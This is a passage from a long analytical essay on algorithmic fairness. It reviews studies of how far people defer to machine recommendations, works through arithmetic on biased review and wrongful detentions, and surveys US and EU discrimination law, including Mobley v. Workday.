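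Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than people. They also conclude that participants followed the machine more when it agreed with their own preferences. Participants may not have trusted it more in those cases, though. Their preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one. If the grade and a person's own taste favour the same applicant, that person will agree with the machine more often even if the machine's influence never changes.

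A fair test of the first premise must give some people advice from a machine and others the same advice from a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) did this in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The experiment found no *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

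A second experiment, with 904 participants, got the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype, called *selective adherence*, did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

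The published version of the study adds a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. These experiments compare the two sources of advice directly and count against the first premise, though they could have missed a small difference.

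Professional experience can also influence which advice people accept. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Selten and colleagues point out that this lets officers correct a faulty system but limits how far a fair system can correct biased officers.

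Research on real courts suggests that judges often disregard risk scores. In 2002, Virginia introduced a tool that scores offenders' risk to guide sentencing, and the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied its effects. According to a summary in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023), the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges were more lenient towards young defendants than if they had followed the scores alone, and more likely to give a lenient sentence to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

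Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. This shows that a judge can take a machine's advice seriously and still treat people unequally by deciding when to ignore it. It is unclear from this result whether the scores or the judges' exceptions contributed more to the increase.

### How a fair recommendation can lead to an unfair decision

The experiments so far mostly test whether people follow advice, but *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) examines what people infer from it. In its model, a decision-maker starts with an exaggerated belief about the difference between two groups, then sees a machine's prediction and updates the belief as well as possible. The final decision can be unfair even though the decision-maker doesn't dislike either group, misunderstand the prediction or defer to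 it too much.

Suppose a recruiter must predict how applicants with identical qualifications will do on a work test. The recruiter expects an average of 70 points from group A and 50 from group B. The true averages are 64 and 60, and the groups are the same size.

- A machine that ignores group membership predicts 62 for everyone. The recruiter had expected an overall average of 60 and moves it up to 62, but learns nothing about the difference between the groups. The new estimates are 72 and 52, so the gap is still 20 points.
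- A machine that uses group membership predicts 64 for group A and 60 for group B. If the recruiter trusts these figures completely, the gap falls to 4 points. If the recruiter gives them three-quarters of the weight and the old beliefs one-quarter, it falls to 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 8 points.

If the employer used the predictions directly, the machine that ignores group membership would produce no gap, and the one that uses it would produce a gap of 4 points. When the recruiter makes the decision, the machine that ignores group membership produces the larger gap. Leaving out group membership makes the machine look fairer but also removes the information that could have corrected the recruiter.

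Gillis and colleagues tested this with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about other people's scores on a maths test. Each participant saw a test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar people. This average covered either men and women together or only people of the test-taker's sex. Women had done better on the test, but participants who saw the combined average predicted higher scores for men. With separate averages, the difference between predictions for men and women was too small to distinguish from zero.

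These preliminary results fit the model, but the cause may not have been simple prejudice against women. When the researchers compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw the combined average rated them about equally. The mistake seems to have come from misunderstanding how education relates to maths scores among men and women. Whatever the cause, an audit of the combined average alone would have found no gap between the sexes.

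Ge and colleagues examine how a fair recommendation can also go wrong if people follow it for one group and ignore it for the other. Suppose loan officers approve 70% of reliable borrowers in group A and 50% in group B. A machine recommends approving 80% in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. If the officers follow the machine only for group A, they will approve 80% there and still 50% in group B, which widens the gap from 20 points to 30.

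Now suppose the machine recommends 60% in both groups. The gap stays at 20 points if the officers ignore the advice, falls to 10 if they follow it for only one group, and falls to zero if they follow it for both. Whichever advice they follow, the gap cannot grow. Ge and colleagues call a recommendation with this property *compliance-robustly fair*.

They prove that a machine has this property only if its own gap is no larger than the human gap. For every type of applicant, it must also recommend approval at least as often as people do in the group they treat worse, and no more often than people do in the group they treat better.

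The second condition can rule out good recommendations. In the example, it prevents the machine from recommending loans for more than 70% of reliable borrowers in group A, even if the bank could safely lend to 80%. This is close to the levelling down described earlier. If the human decisions have no gap, only a copy of them is certain not to create one, and a copy would be useless. Ge and colleagues also show that it may be impossible for a machine to be fair by itself, remain fair however people use it, and be more accurate than those people, all at once.

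### The public and the people judged

If the public cares less about discrimination by machines, institutions have less reason to look for it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2022) compared people's reactions to sex discrimination in hiring by an algorithm and by a person. People were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated, and less likely to find the company legally liable. They also gave the company less credit when an algorithm, rather than its employees, reduced gender inequality.

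According to an earlier manuscript of the study, this is because people don't think machines have a motive to be prejudiced. In one experiment with more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even participants who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm caused it. In another, people became angrier when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. This was probably because they now had somebody to blame.

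Lower outrage does not necessarily mean people underestimate the harm, because malice may deserve extra anger even if the rejected applicant loses the job either way. The finding on liability is more worrying, because a company that expects to avoid responsibility has less reason to correct its software.

One of the same researchers later co-wrote a conference poster that seems to contradict this explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants. People thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. So it isn't clear that the public gives machines the benefit of the doubt.

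People also don't generally prefer machines to make decisions about them. Bigman and Gray (2018) considered whether people object to machines making moral decisions because machines seem unable to feel. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that more than a billion people let Google Maps choose their routes and millions let dating websites suggest partners, but that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions or for tasks that seem subjective. This preference can shift when people worry about human bias. Bigman, Yam and colleagues find in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* that the threat of unequal treatment makes people more favourable to algorithms in medicine.

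There is less evidence about whether people are slower to challenge a decision about them when a machine makes it. Applicants in the Philippine recruitment experiment reported less sex discrimination after an interview with AI, but they may not have suspected a machine of sexism.

Some people cannot challenge a machine effectively. When Arkansas began using software to decide how much home care disabled people received, the software cut the help for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, by 20 hours a week. Nobody could tell Dobbs why. A court case eventually revealed mistakes in the software that affected people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. This was a serious failure, but it does not show that Dobbs would have found it easier to appeal a caseworker's decision.

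### Courts and other institutions

An institution can defer to a machine through its rules, whatever its staff think of the machine. The best-known legal case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin judge had referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores at sentencing. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the tool worked because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use such a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The court also required any pre-sentence report containing COMPAS scores to include written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores compare offenders with a national sample and had not been validated for Wisconsin, and that studies had raised questions about whether such scores disproportionately rate minority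 offenders as high risk. The warnings must also state that these tools need regular monitoring and updating, and that COMPAS was designed for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

In *Robophobia* (2022), the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods treats the decision as an example of excessive suspicion of machines. Judges receive no written warning about their own intuitions, although those can be biased too. But the court also let a sentencing judge consider a calculation that the defendant could not inspect. If a probation officer had described Loomis as dangerous, the defence could have asked the officer why. The ruling therefore calls for more caution about COMPAS than about a human opinion, but allows less scrutiny of it.

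The warnings may also do little to correct errors. A judge who reads that the scores might overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know by how much, or whether the score in this case is wrong. The judge could ignore the score, reduce it by a guess or use it as before, and all three would be consistent with having read the warning.

### The case that people are biased against machines

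Woods argues that, contrary to the usual worry, people more often defer to machines too little than too much. He calls the bias against machine decision-makers *robophobia*, and thinks it leads people to choose worse human decisions over better machine ones. He would judge a machine by whether it outperforms the current method, not by whether it has flaws.

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Patients prefer a human provider even when researchers tell them that the machine is more effective, and people think less of doctors who use computerized aids. Doctors also tend to trust their own intuition over statistical models that perform better. Ge and colleagues describe a similar result among radiologists. Access to AI that was substantially more accurate than the radiologists did not improve their diagnoses on average, because they followed its advice in the wrong cases.

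People may also punish machines more for the same mistake. Woods cites a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for the same conduct, and awarded more money to the self-driving vehicle's victims. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had trusted an algorithm lost almost all faith in it after seeing it make a mistake, but did not react this way to human mistakes.

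Fairness standards can also be stricter for machines than for people. Critics demand that risk scores satisfy measures of fairness that cannot all be satisfied together. They demand that software explain its decisions, although officials often refuse visas or loans without giving reasons. Narayanan counts Amazon's decision to drop its biased hiring tool as a success for bias testing. Woods objects that none of the news articles about the tool offered evidence that it was worse than Amazon's human recruiters. Both could be right, since a test can reveal a real bias in a hiring tool without showing that human recruiters are less biased.

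Some of Woods's other examples have little to do with deference. Vandals destroyed a hitchhiking robot in Philadelphia, and films often portray robots as killers, but neither shows whether a welfare official will question a risk score. Woods himself says that people sometimes rely too much on machines, including machines they distrusted at first.

That change over time may explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Many studies of aversion ask people to choose between a human and a machine, or to say which they would prefer. An official whose office has already bought the software doesn't face that choice. The recommendation is on the screen, the official has many cases to get through, and disagreeing takes effort, so even someone who would have voted against buying the tool may follow it.

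The tasks differ too. Wilson and colleagues gave people four minutes to choose between equally qualified candidates, so the machine's advice was almost the only reason to prefer one over another. Gaudeul and colleagues paid professionals for choosing well, told them how the applicants differed and reminded them of their own stated preferences. Unsurprisingly, the professionals relied on the machine less. Dutch police officers could compare the machine's advice with their years of experience.

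Deference probably also depends on whether people can see the machine's mistakes. Dietvorst's participants lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it err. But because of the selective labels problem, banks and courts never learn which of their refusals and detentions were mistakes, so these errors may never trigger algorithm aversion.

The findings suggest that people can defer to a machine when the choice is close, time is short and errors are hard to see, but they do not support the first premise as a general rule. Much of the work in hiring, welfare and the courts is done under those conditions, though people might then defer to a human adviser too.

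### Whether deference justifies a stricter standard

Suppose the first premise is true in some office, and its staff check the machine less than they check each other. According to the second premise, they will correct fewer of its errors, but that depends on how good they are at checking. Imagine a machine that gets 800 of 1,000 decisions right. A reviewer overrules 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and is right to do so in 40 cases. The review removes 40 errors but adds 60, so the number of correct decisions falls to 780, and more deference would have been better.

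Something like this may have happened in the experiment with Italian and German professionals. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the machine, although the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so this advantage may be exaggerated. Reviewers in real offices also seldom learn whether they were right to overrule a recommendation, which makes it hard to get better at judging when to do so.

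Software errors can also be easier to correct than human ones once found. A programmer can fix a faulty rule for everyone at once, while a court system with 170 biased judges has to persuade or replace them one by one. A machine's errors may therefore go unnoticed for longer but disappear faster after someone notices them. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone is looking for errors.

If reviewers do correct fewer of the machine's errors, the third premise follows by simple arithmetic. Return to the rule that wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the outcome in group A and 40 of the 680 in group B, and suppose human caseworkers make the same number of mistakes. Reviewers catch 30% of the caseworkers' wrongful flags but only 10% of the machine's, with the same shares in both groups:

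| | Caseworkers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates before review (A / B) | 20% / 5.9% | 20% / 5.9% |
| Wrongful flags left after review (A / B) | 70 / 28 | 90 / 36 |
| False positive rates after review (A / B) | 14% / 4.1% | 18% / 5.3% |
| Gap after review | 9.9 points | 12.7 points |

The machine and the caseworkers looked equally biased before review, but after review the machine harms more people and leaves a wider gap between the groups. To do no more harm than the caseworkers, it would need false positive rates before review of about 15.6% in group A and 4.6% in group B. In general, its rates must be no higher than the human rates multiplied by the share of human errors left uncorrected and divided by the share of machine errors left uncorrected. Here that multiplier is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78.

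The result changes if reviewers favour one group. Suppose they correct half the wrongful flags in group B and none in group A. Group B's false positive rate falls to 2.9%, and the gap widens from 14.1 to 17.1 points. Twenty people are better off, but the final decisions are less equal than the machine's. The leniency that Virginia's judges showed to high-scoring white defendants could widen a gap in much the same way.

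The fourth premise is true only if the standard applies to the machine's output before review. An auditor who measures the final decisions has already counted every error that reviewers missed. In the table, comparing 18% with 14% already shows that the machine does worse. Requiring the machine to beat the caseworkers by an extra margin would count the same deference twice.

A defender of machines can also reply that the problem is poor review, which calls for better review rather than a stricter limit on the gap. A stricter limit would not give Dobbs an explanation or a way to appeal. A bank could meet it by levelling down, and its staff would still approve the machine's decisions without reading them. If the limit were too strict, the bank might keep loan officers who treat both groups worse than the machine does.

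Better review is not easy to achieve, though. European law already requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but the experiments show that having a person in the process guarantees very little. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that such rules are therefore inadequate and calls for additional measures, including funding to assess a system's effects.

The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a machine and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. The researchers also recommend monitoring when staff overrule the machine, which could reveal whether they make exceptions mainly for one group. There is less evidence for training. The University of Washington reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, but no direct comparison in the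 study between taking the test before choosing candidates and taking it after showed a statistically significant difference.

If an institution cannot improve its review process before it starts using a machine, it has to judge the machine's decisions together with the review they will actually receive. A stricter standard for the machine's output is then reasonable if there is evidence that staff in that office correct a smaller share of the machine's errors than of one another's. If they correct a larger share, the same reasoning allows the machine a higher error rate than the caseworkers. The institution can find out which is true by randomly assigning similar cases to caseworkers or the machine, giving each decision its normal review, and comparing the final decisions.

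## The argument for using a machine that is less biased than people

In *Want Less-Biased Decisions?*, Miller (2018) argues that an institution should use a machine if a trial shows that starting from the machine's output makes the institution's final decisions less biased. Miller complains that critics of algorithms describe a system's flaws but rarely ask how well the institution would do without it.

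### The case for switching

Miller cites five examples. Automated underwriting predicted mortgage defaults more accurately than loan officers did and raised approval rates, especially for underserved applicants. A software company's screening algorithm was more likely than human screeners to choose interviewees who lacked personal referrals or degrees from prestigious universities. Using the New York bail algorithm could have meant jailing far fewer people with no increase in crime. A magazine report described a tool for screening child-abuse reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as "less bad at weighing biases" than human screeners. Firms choosing directors were more likely than an algorithm to pick men with large networks and a background in finance.

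Miller writes that in all five cases, people decided so badly that an algorithm could improve accuracy and reduce bias at the same time. Miller calls this a Pareto improvement.

The examples don't support Miller's broader claim that decades of research all point the same way. Researchers had only compared the bail and boardroom algorithms with past decisions, and neither algorithm had replaced anyone. Arnold and colleagues later found that, among equally risky defendants, a standard bail algorithm had a larger racial gap than New York's judges. But the argument still applies to any machine that is less biased than the people now doing the job, even if other machines are not.

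Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, also argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination can be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person. A recruiter who rejects someone because of race can give another reason, and may not know the real one. The designers of an algorithm have to choose an outcome to predict, facts to predict it from and past cases to train it on, and an investigator can examine each choice. The investigator can also submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's race, which wouldn't work with a recruiter who remembered the first version. They add that the law must make organizations keep the necessary records and open them to investigators.

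The combined argument is strong. A court has to detain some defendants and release others. If its judges detain 400 harmless people a year, and a machine would detain 300 without increasing the number of dangerous people released, then keeping the judges means jailing another 100 harmless people every year. Refusing the machine may feel cautious only because nobody has to sign an order jailing those extra 100 people. The machine's bias is no reason to prefer judges who are more biased, and that bias should be easier to find and remove than theirs.

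### When some measures improve and others get worse

Miller's examples cover only a few outcomes each, so they can't establish an improvement on every outcome that matters. In practice, a machine will often do better on some measures and worse on others. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants who would commit no offence if released. Each of three machines would cut the total number of wrongful detentions from 400 to 300:

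| | Wrongly detained, group A | Wrongly detained, group B | Gap between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 150 | 250 | 10 points |
| Machine 1 | 80 | 220 | 14 points |
| Machine 2 | 160 | 140 | 2 points |
| Machine 3 | 30 | 270 | 24 points |

Machine 1 wrongly detains fewer people in both groups but widens the gap between them. Harmless defendants in group B have no reason to want the judges back, because their risk of wrongful detention has fallen from 25% to 22%. They can still object that group A received 70% of the improvement. That objection is stronger if the court could have divided the improvement more evenly. If the groups' base rates differ, some of the gap may be unavoidable when predictions are equally reliable for both groups.

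Machine 3 jails 20 more harmless people in group B and 120 fewer in group A. Group B can reasonably object even though the total falls, because its members would bear a new harm for the benefit of a group that was already better off.

Machine 2 also makes group A worse off, since ten more of its harmless members go to jail. Group A's objection is weaker if the judges' bias was the reason its harmless members had been less likely to be jailed than group B's, because nobody is entitled to keep the benefit of a bias. But group A would have a good complaint if the court could have helped group B as much without hurting group A.

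Some people will be worse off under any of these machines, including some whom the judges would have released. That can't be enough to rule out a change, since the same thing happens when a court replaces a bad judge with a better one.

The New York algorithm would have reduced missed court dates, but Arnold and colleagues' version had a wider racial gap than the judges, mostly because it was lenient towards white defendants who would have missed court. A Black defendant who would have appeared in court therefore has little reason to prefer the judges, but one who would have missed court can complain that the algorithm would more readily release a white defendant who would have done the same. That complaint holds even if fewer court dates are missed overall, particularly since Arnold and colleagues found a way to remove the gap.

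### Better than people, or as good as possible

Comparing a machine with present practice is right for someone who has only those two options, such as a judge who has been given a score and can use it or ignore it. A court system deciding what to buy has other options, such as a better model, a different division of work between people and software, or making fewer predictions.

Suppose a second model costs no more than the first and would lead the court to wrongly detain 250 people a year instead of 300. If the court buys the first anyway, it needlessly jails 50 harmless people each year. The fact that judges used to wrongly jail 400 does not justify jailing those 50. Medical researchers follow the same principle. When an effective treatment already exists, they normally test a new drug against it, because doing better than no treatment would be a poor reason to prescribe the drug.

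If the better model is still two years away, keeping the judges until then means 200 more wrongful detentions than using the first model straight away. The better model would then prevent 50 more a year than the first, so waiting leads to fewer wrongful detentions overall only after six years. The court would do best to use the first model now and replace it later. That plan fails if a long contract prevents the replacement, or if the court stops looking for something better once it has a model that does better than its judges.

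Combining people and machines is a popular alternative, but the combination has to be tested for fairness separately. After the results from Virginia's courts, nobody can assume that a judge who uses a risk score will be at least as fair as the judge alone or the score alone, whichever is fairer.

Some decisions can also be avoided. In 2020 New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, which left judges with far fewer predictions to make. A court can send defendants reminders of their hearings, and a welfare agency can simplify a form that causes innocent mistakes. The finding that an algorithm could detain far fewer people with no more missed court dates is an argument for the algorithm, but it is also evidence that judges had detained many people needlessly. That is a reason to detain fewer people whoever makes the predictions.

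People wronged by a court's model have a strong complaint if the court ignored a better model it could have bought, but a much weaker one if nobody knows how to build a better model. Their complaint falls between these if the court would probably have found a better model by looking. Present practice is therefore a reasonable minimum, but a court that meets it still owes people a serious search for something better.

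Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, calls the question of whether people or machines are more biased a "red herring". Xiang argues that AI is a mirror because it learns from patterns in society and from the choices of its makers, so asking which is fairer is like asking whether a person is more beautiful than their reflection. Xiang would rather ask what the reflection reveals and how to make AI fairer, and thinks people have a particular duty to make it fairer because they created it.

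A model trained to imitate recruiters' past choices will tend to repeat their prejudices, but one trained on what happened after those choices can depart from them. This is how the New York algorithm could disagree with the judges whose cases it learned from. Even then, the data reflect whom police arrested and whom judges released.

Xiang is right that being less biased than people would not make a machine fair, and that an institution preoccupied with the comparison may neglect to improve the machine. But an institution can hardly decide when to use AI and when to use people without comparing them, and Xiang lists that decision as one of three ways to reduce bias.

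### Whether anyone will find and correct the bias

Software makes some kinds of bias easier to detect, but detection still requires data on group membership, access to the system and someone who wants to look for bias. Xiang points out that privacy law discourages companies from collecting the sensitive data that a bias audit needs. In 2018 IBM released a set of face images labelled to help researchers test for bias. IBM was soon sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, as were Microsoft and Google, which had used the images. IBM withdrew the dataset. Other collections of photographs from the same website as IBM's remained available and drew no lawsuits, although they were less useful for finding bias.

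An audit can also miss bias if it combines results that should be examined separately. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, describes Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen people out. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 100 white and 100 Black applicants. At the first employer, the tool accepts 60 white applicants and 30 Black applicants, and at the second the numbers are reversed. The tool accepts 90 applicants of each race overall, but at the first employer it accepts Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants.

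Public data are becoming scarcer too. For six decades the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, used employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers to look for signs of discrimination. EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end these reports. In December the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting the data, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Andrea Hsu, 2026). The reports covered workers rather than rejected applicants, so they couldn't be used to calculate a tool's error rates, but they helped the agency decide where to look.

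A company may also prefer not to know whether its software is biased. If it tests the software and finds a disparity, rejected applicants could use the results as evidence in court. If it then adjusts the software, the applicants who lose out from the change may sue instead. Xiang fears that the law will reward developers for staying ignorant of bias or hiding it.

A defender of machines can reply that bias is harder to find and correct in people, which is probably true of a single recruiter. But this argument is about what an investigator could do. Institutions that cite it should be able to say who tests their system, what data that person uses and what happens after a bad result. Without those arrangements, the errors the machine already avoids count in its favor, but possible future corrections do not.

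### The baseline in discrimination law

Being fairer than people is not a defence under US employment law. The main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, recognizes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating a person worse because of a trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that workers must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule would exclude many more women than men, so the employer has to show that the job requires it.

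The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Most biased software would fall under disparate impact, since its makers seldom intend to exclude anyone. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, outlines the usual test:

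1. The person suing shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The first step compares the groups' selection rates under the current practice, much as demographic parity does. The second is about whether the practice predicts job performance. The third compares the practice with its alternatives. None of these steps automatically takes the previous human recruiters into account.

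Suppose recruiters used to interview 50% of the applicants in group A and 25% in group B. A machine raises group B's share to 35% and leaves group A's unchanged. Group B applicants are now 70% as likely as group A applicants to get an interview, up from 50%, but this is still below the 80% set by the four-fifths rule of thumb. If another model predicts performance equally well and selects 43% of group B for interviews, the employer could lose a discrimination case even though its machine improved on its recruiters.

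How much human recruiters discriminated can matter indirectly. Returning to them is an obvious alternative if they were fairer than the machine and chose equally good workers, but rejected applicants can't propose it as the less discriminatory alternative if the recruiters discriminated more. The test also allows a machine that is more biased than people if it serves the business well and nobody can identify a workable replacement. The company that made the software usually has the data and expertise to search for alternatives, which gives it a large advantage.

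### Legal limits on correcting a model

The law on disparate treatment restricts how a developer can remove a disparity. Several methods described earlier set different thresholds for different groups or change people's scores according to their group. In employment, the 1991 Act forbids adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, but the court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost.

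In 2023 the US Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Xiang thinks courts could use the same reasoning to declare many proposed methods for reducing algorithmic bias illegal. Earlier rulings had forbidden quotas and point systems but let admissions officers consider race as one factor among many. An officer could do that without writing down how much race counted, whereas an algorithm has to use a number. Kleinberg, Sunstein and their co-authors regard this openness as an advantage of algorithms, but it also makes a correction for bias easier to challenge.

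Some corrections carry less risk. A developer can gather better data, replace a misleading prediction target such as health-care costs, or choose the less discriminatory of two models that both ignore race. None of these treats an individual applicant differently because of race, although the developer needs to know people's race to measure the disparity. The corrected New York bail algorithm is harder to classify, because a court might see its adjustments to people's records as treating defendants differently by race.

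Employers have also lost some official protection. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on when an employer could take race or sex into account to correct an imbalance. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the change does not reverse the Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* and *Johnson*, which allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans.

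### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) dates the change to April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate this kind of liability from their civil rights enforcement. The EEOC then dropped its disparate-impact cases, and its June 2026 enforcement plan gives priority to intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the plan, citing the growing use in employment of AI tools with "inherent biases."

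On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Knappenberger reports that the office believes disparate impact doctrine properly covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

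The office recommended three changes to the usual test. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" to a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that is available.

The last requirement could be very demanding if courts took it literally. Title VII doesn't cover bail, but the New York study shows the problem. Requiring the algorithm to keep the judges' racial mix shrank its reduction in missed court dates by only 0.1 percentage points. Most people would call the two versions equally good, but a defendant in a lawsuit could argue that the restricted one is less effective. Few alternatives are fully as effective as the original, so a strict reading would rule out most of the repairs researchers have proposed.

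Epstein Becker Green says the opinion binds only the EEOC. It is not a court ruling and does not change Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in federal court. The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda listed a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

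### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on biased hiring software is a private lawsuit, so the federal retreat has not ended it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. HR Dive reports that some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that they were automatic. He sued Workday in February 2023.

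In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let the disparate-impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that having separate rules for software and human decision-makers could severely weaken discrimination law. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

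Lin's order of 22 June 2026 both widened and narrowed the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that claims under California's employment law can proceed even for people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also kept a disability claim alleging that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and the theory that Workday was liable as an employer in its own right, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

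These rulings concern which claims can go forward. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, saying its tools consider only job qualifications and its customers control their own hiring.

BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of much larger groups. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

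Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejection or silence at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing even if a feature had halved one group's chances. BIN 1340 cites the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's recruiting system in 2024, or about eight offers for every 100 applications. A proper test would compare success rates by age, race and sex at employers with and without the feature.

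After more than three years of litigation, the two sides still disagree about which people the software scored. This counts against the claim that machine bias is easy to find, although the obstacle is missing records rather than the software's calculations. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### State and European rules

Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded disparate-impact liability in December 2025, and that Illinois and Maryland passed bills to write it into state law. Mills (2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

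Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, even if human decision-makers would have discriminated more. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and its terms remain in dispute.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies many systems used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties apply even if a system is already less biased than the officials it would replace. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until December 2027 at the latest. The Act also addresses the privacy obstacle that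 Xiang describes by letting providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

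## Objections that remain if the machine is less biased

Even if a machine beats the people it would replace on every listed measure of accuracy and fairness, critics can raise objections that error rates do not settle. These concern who suffers the errors, why people differ, and what a court or an employer owes to someone it turns away.

### One model in place of many people

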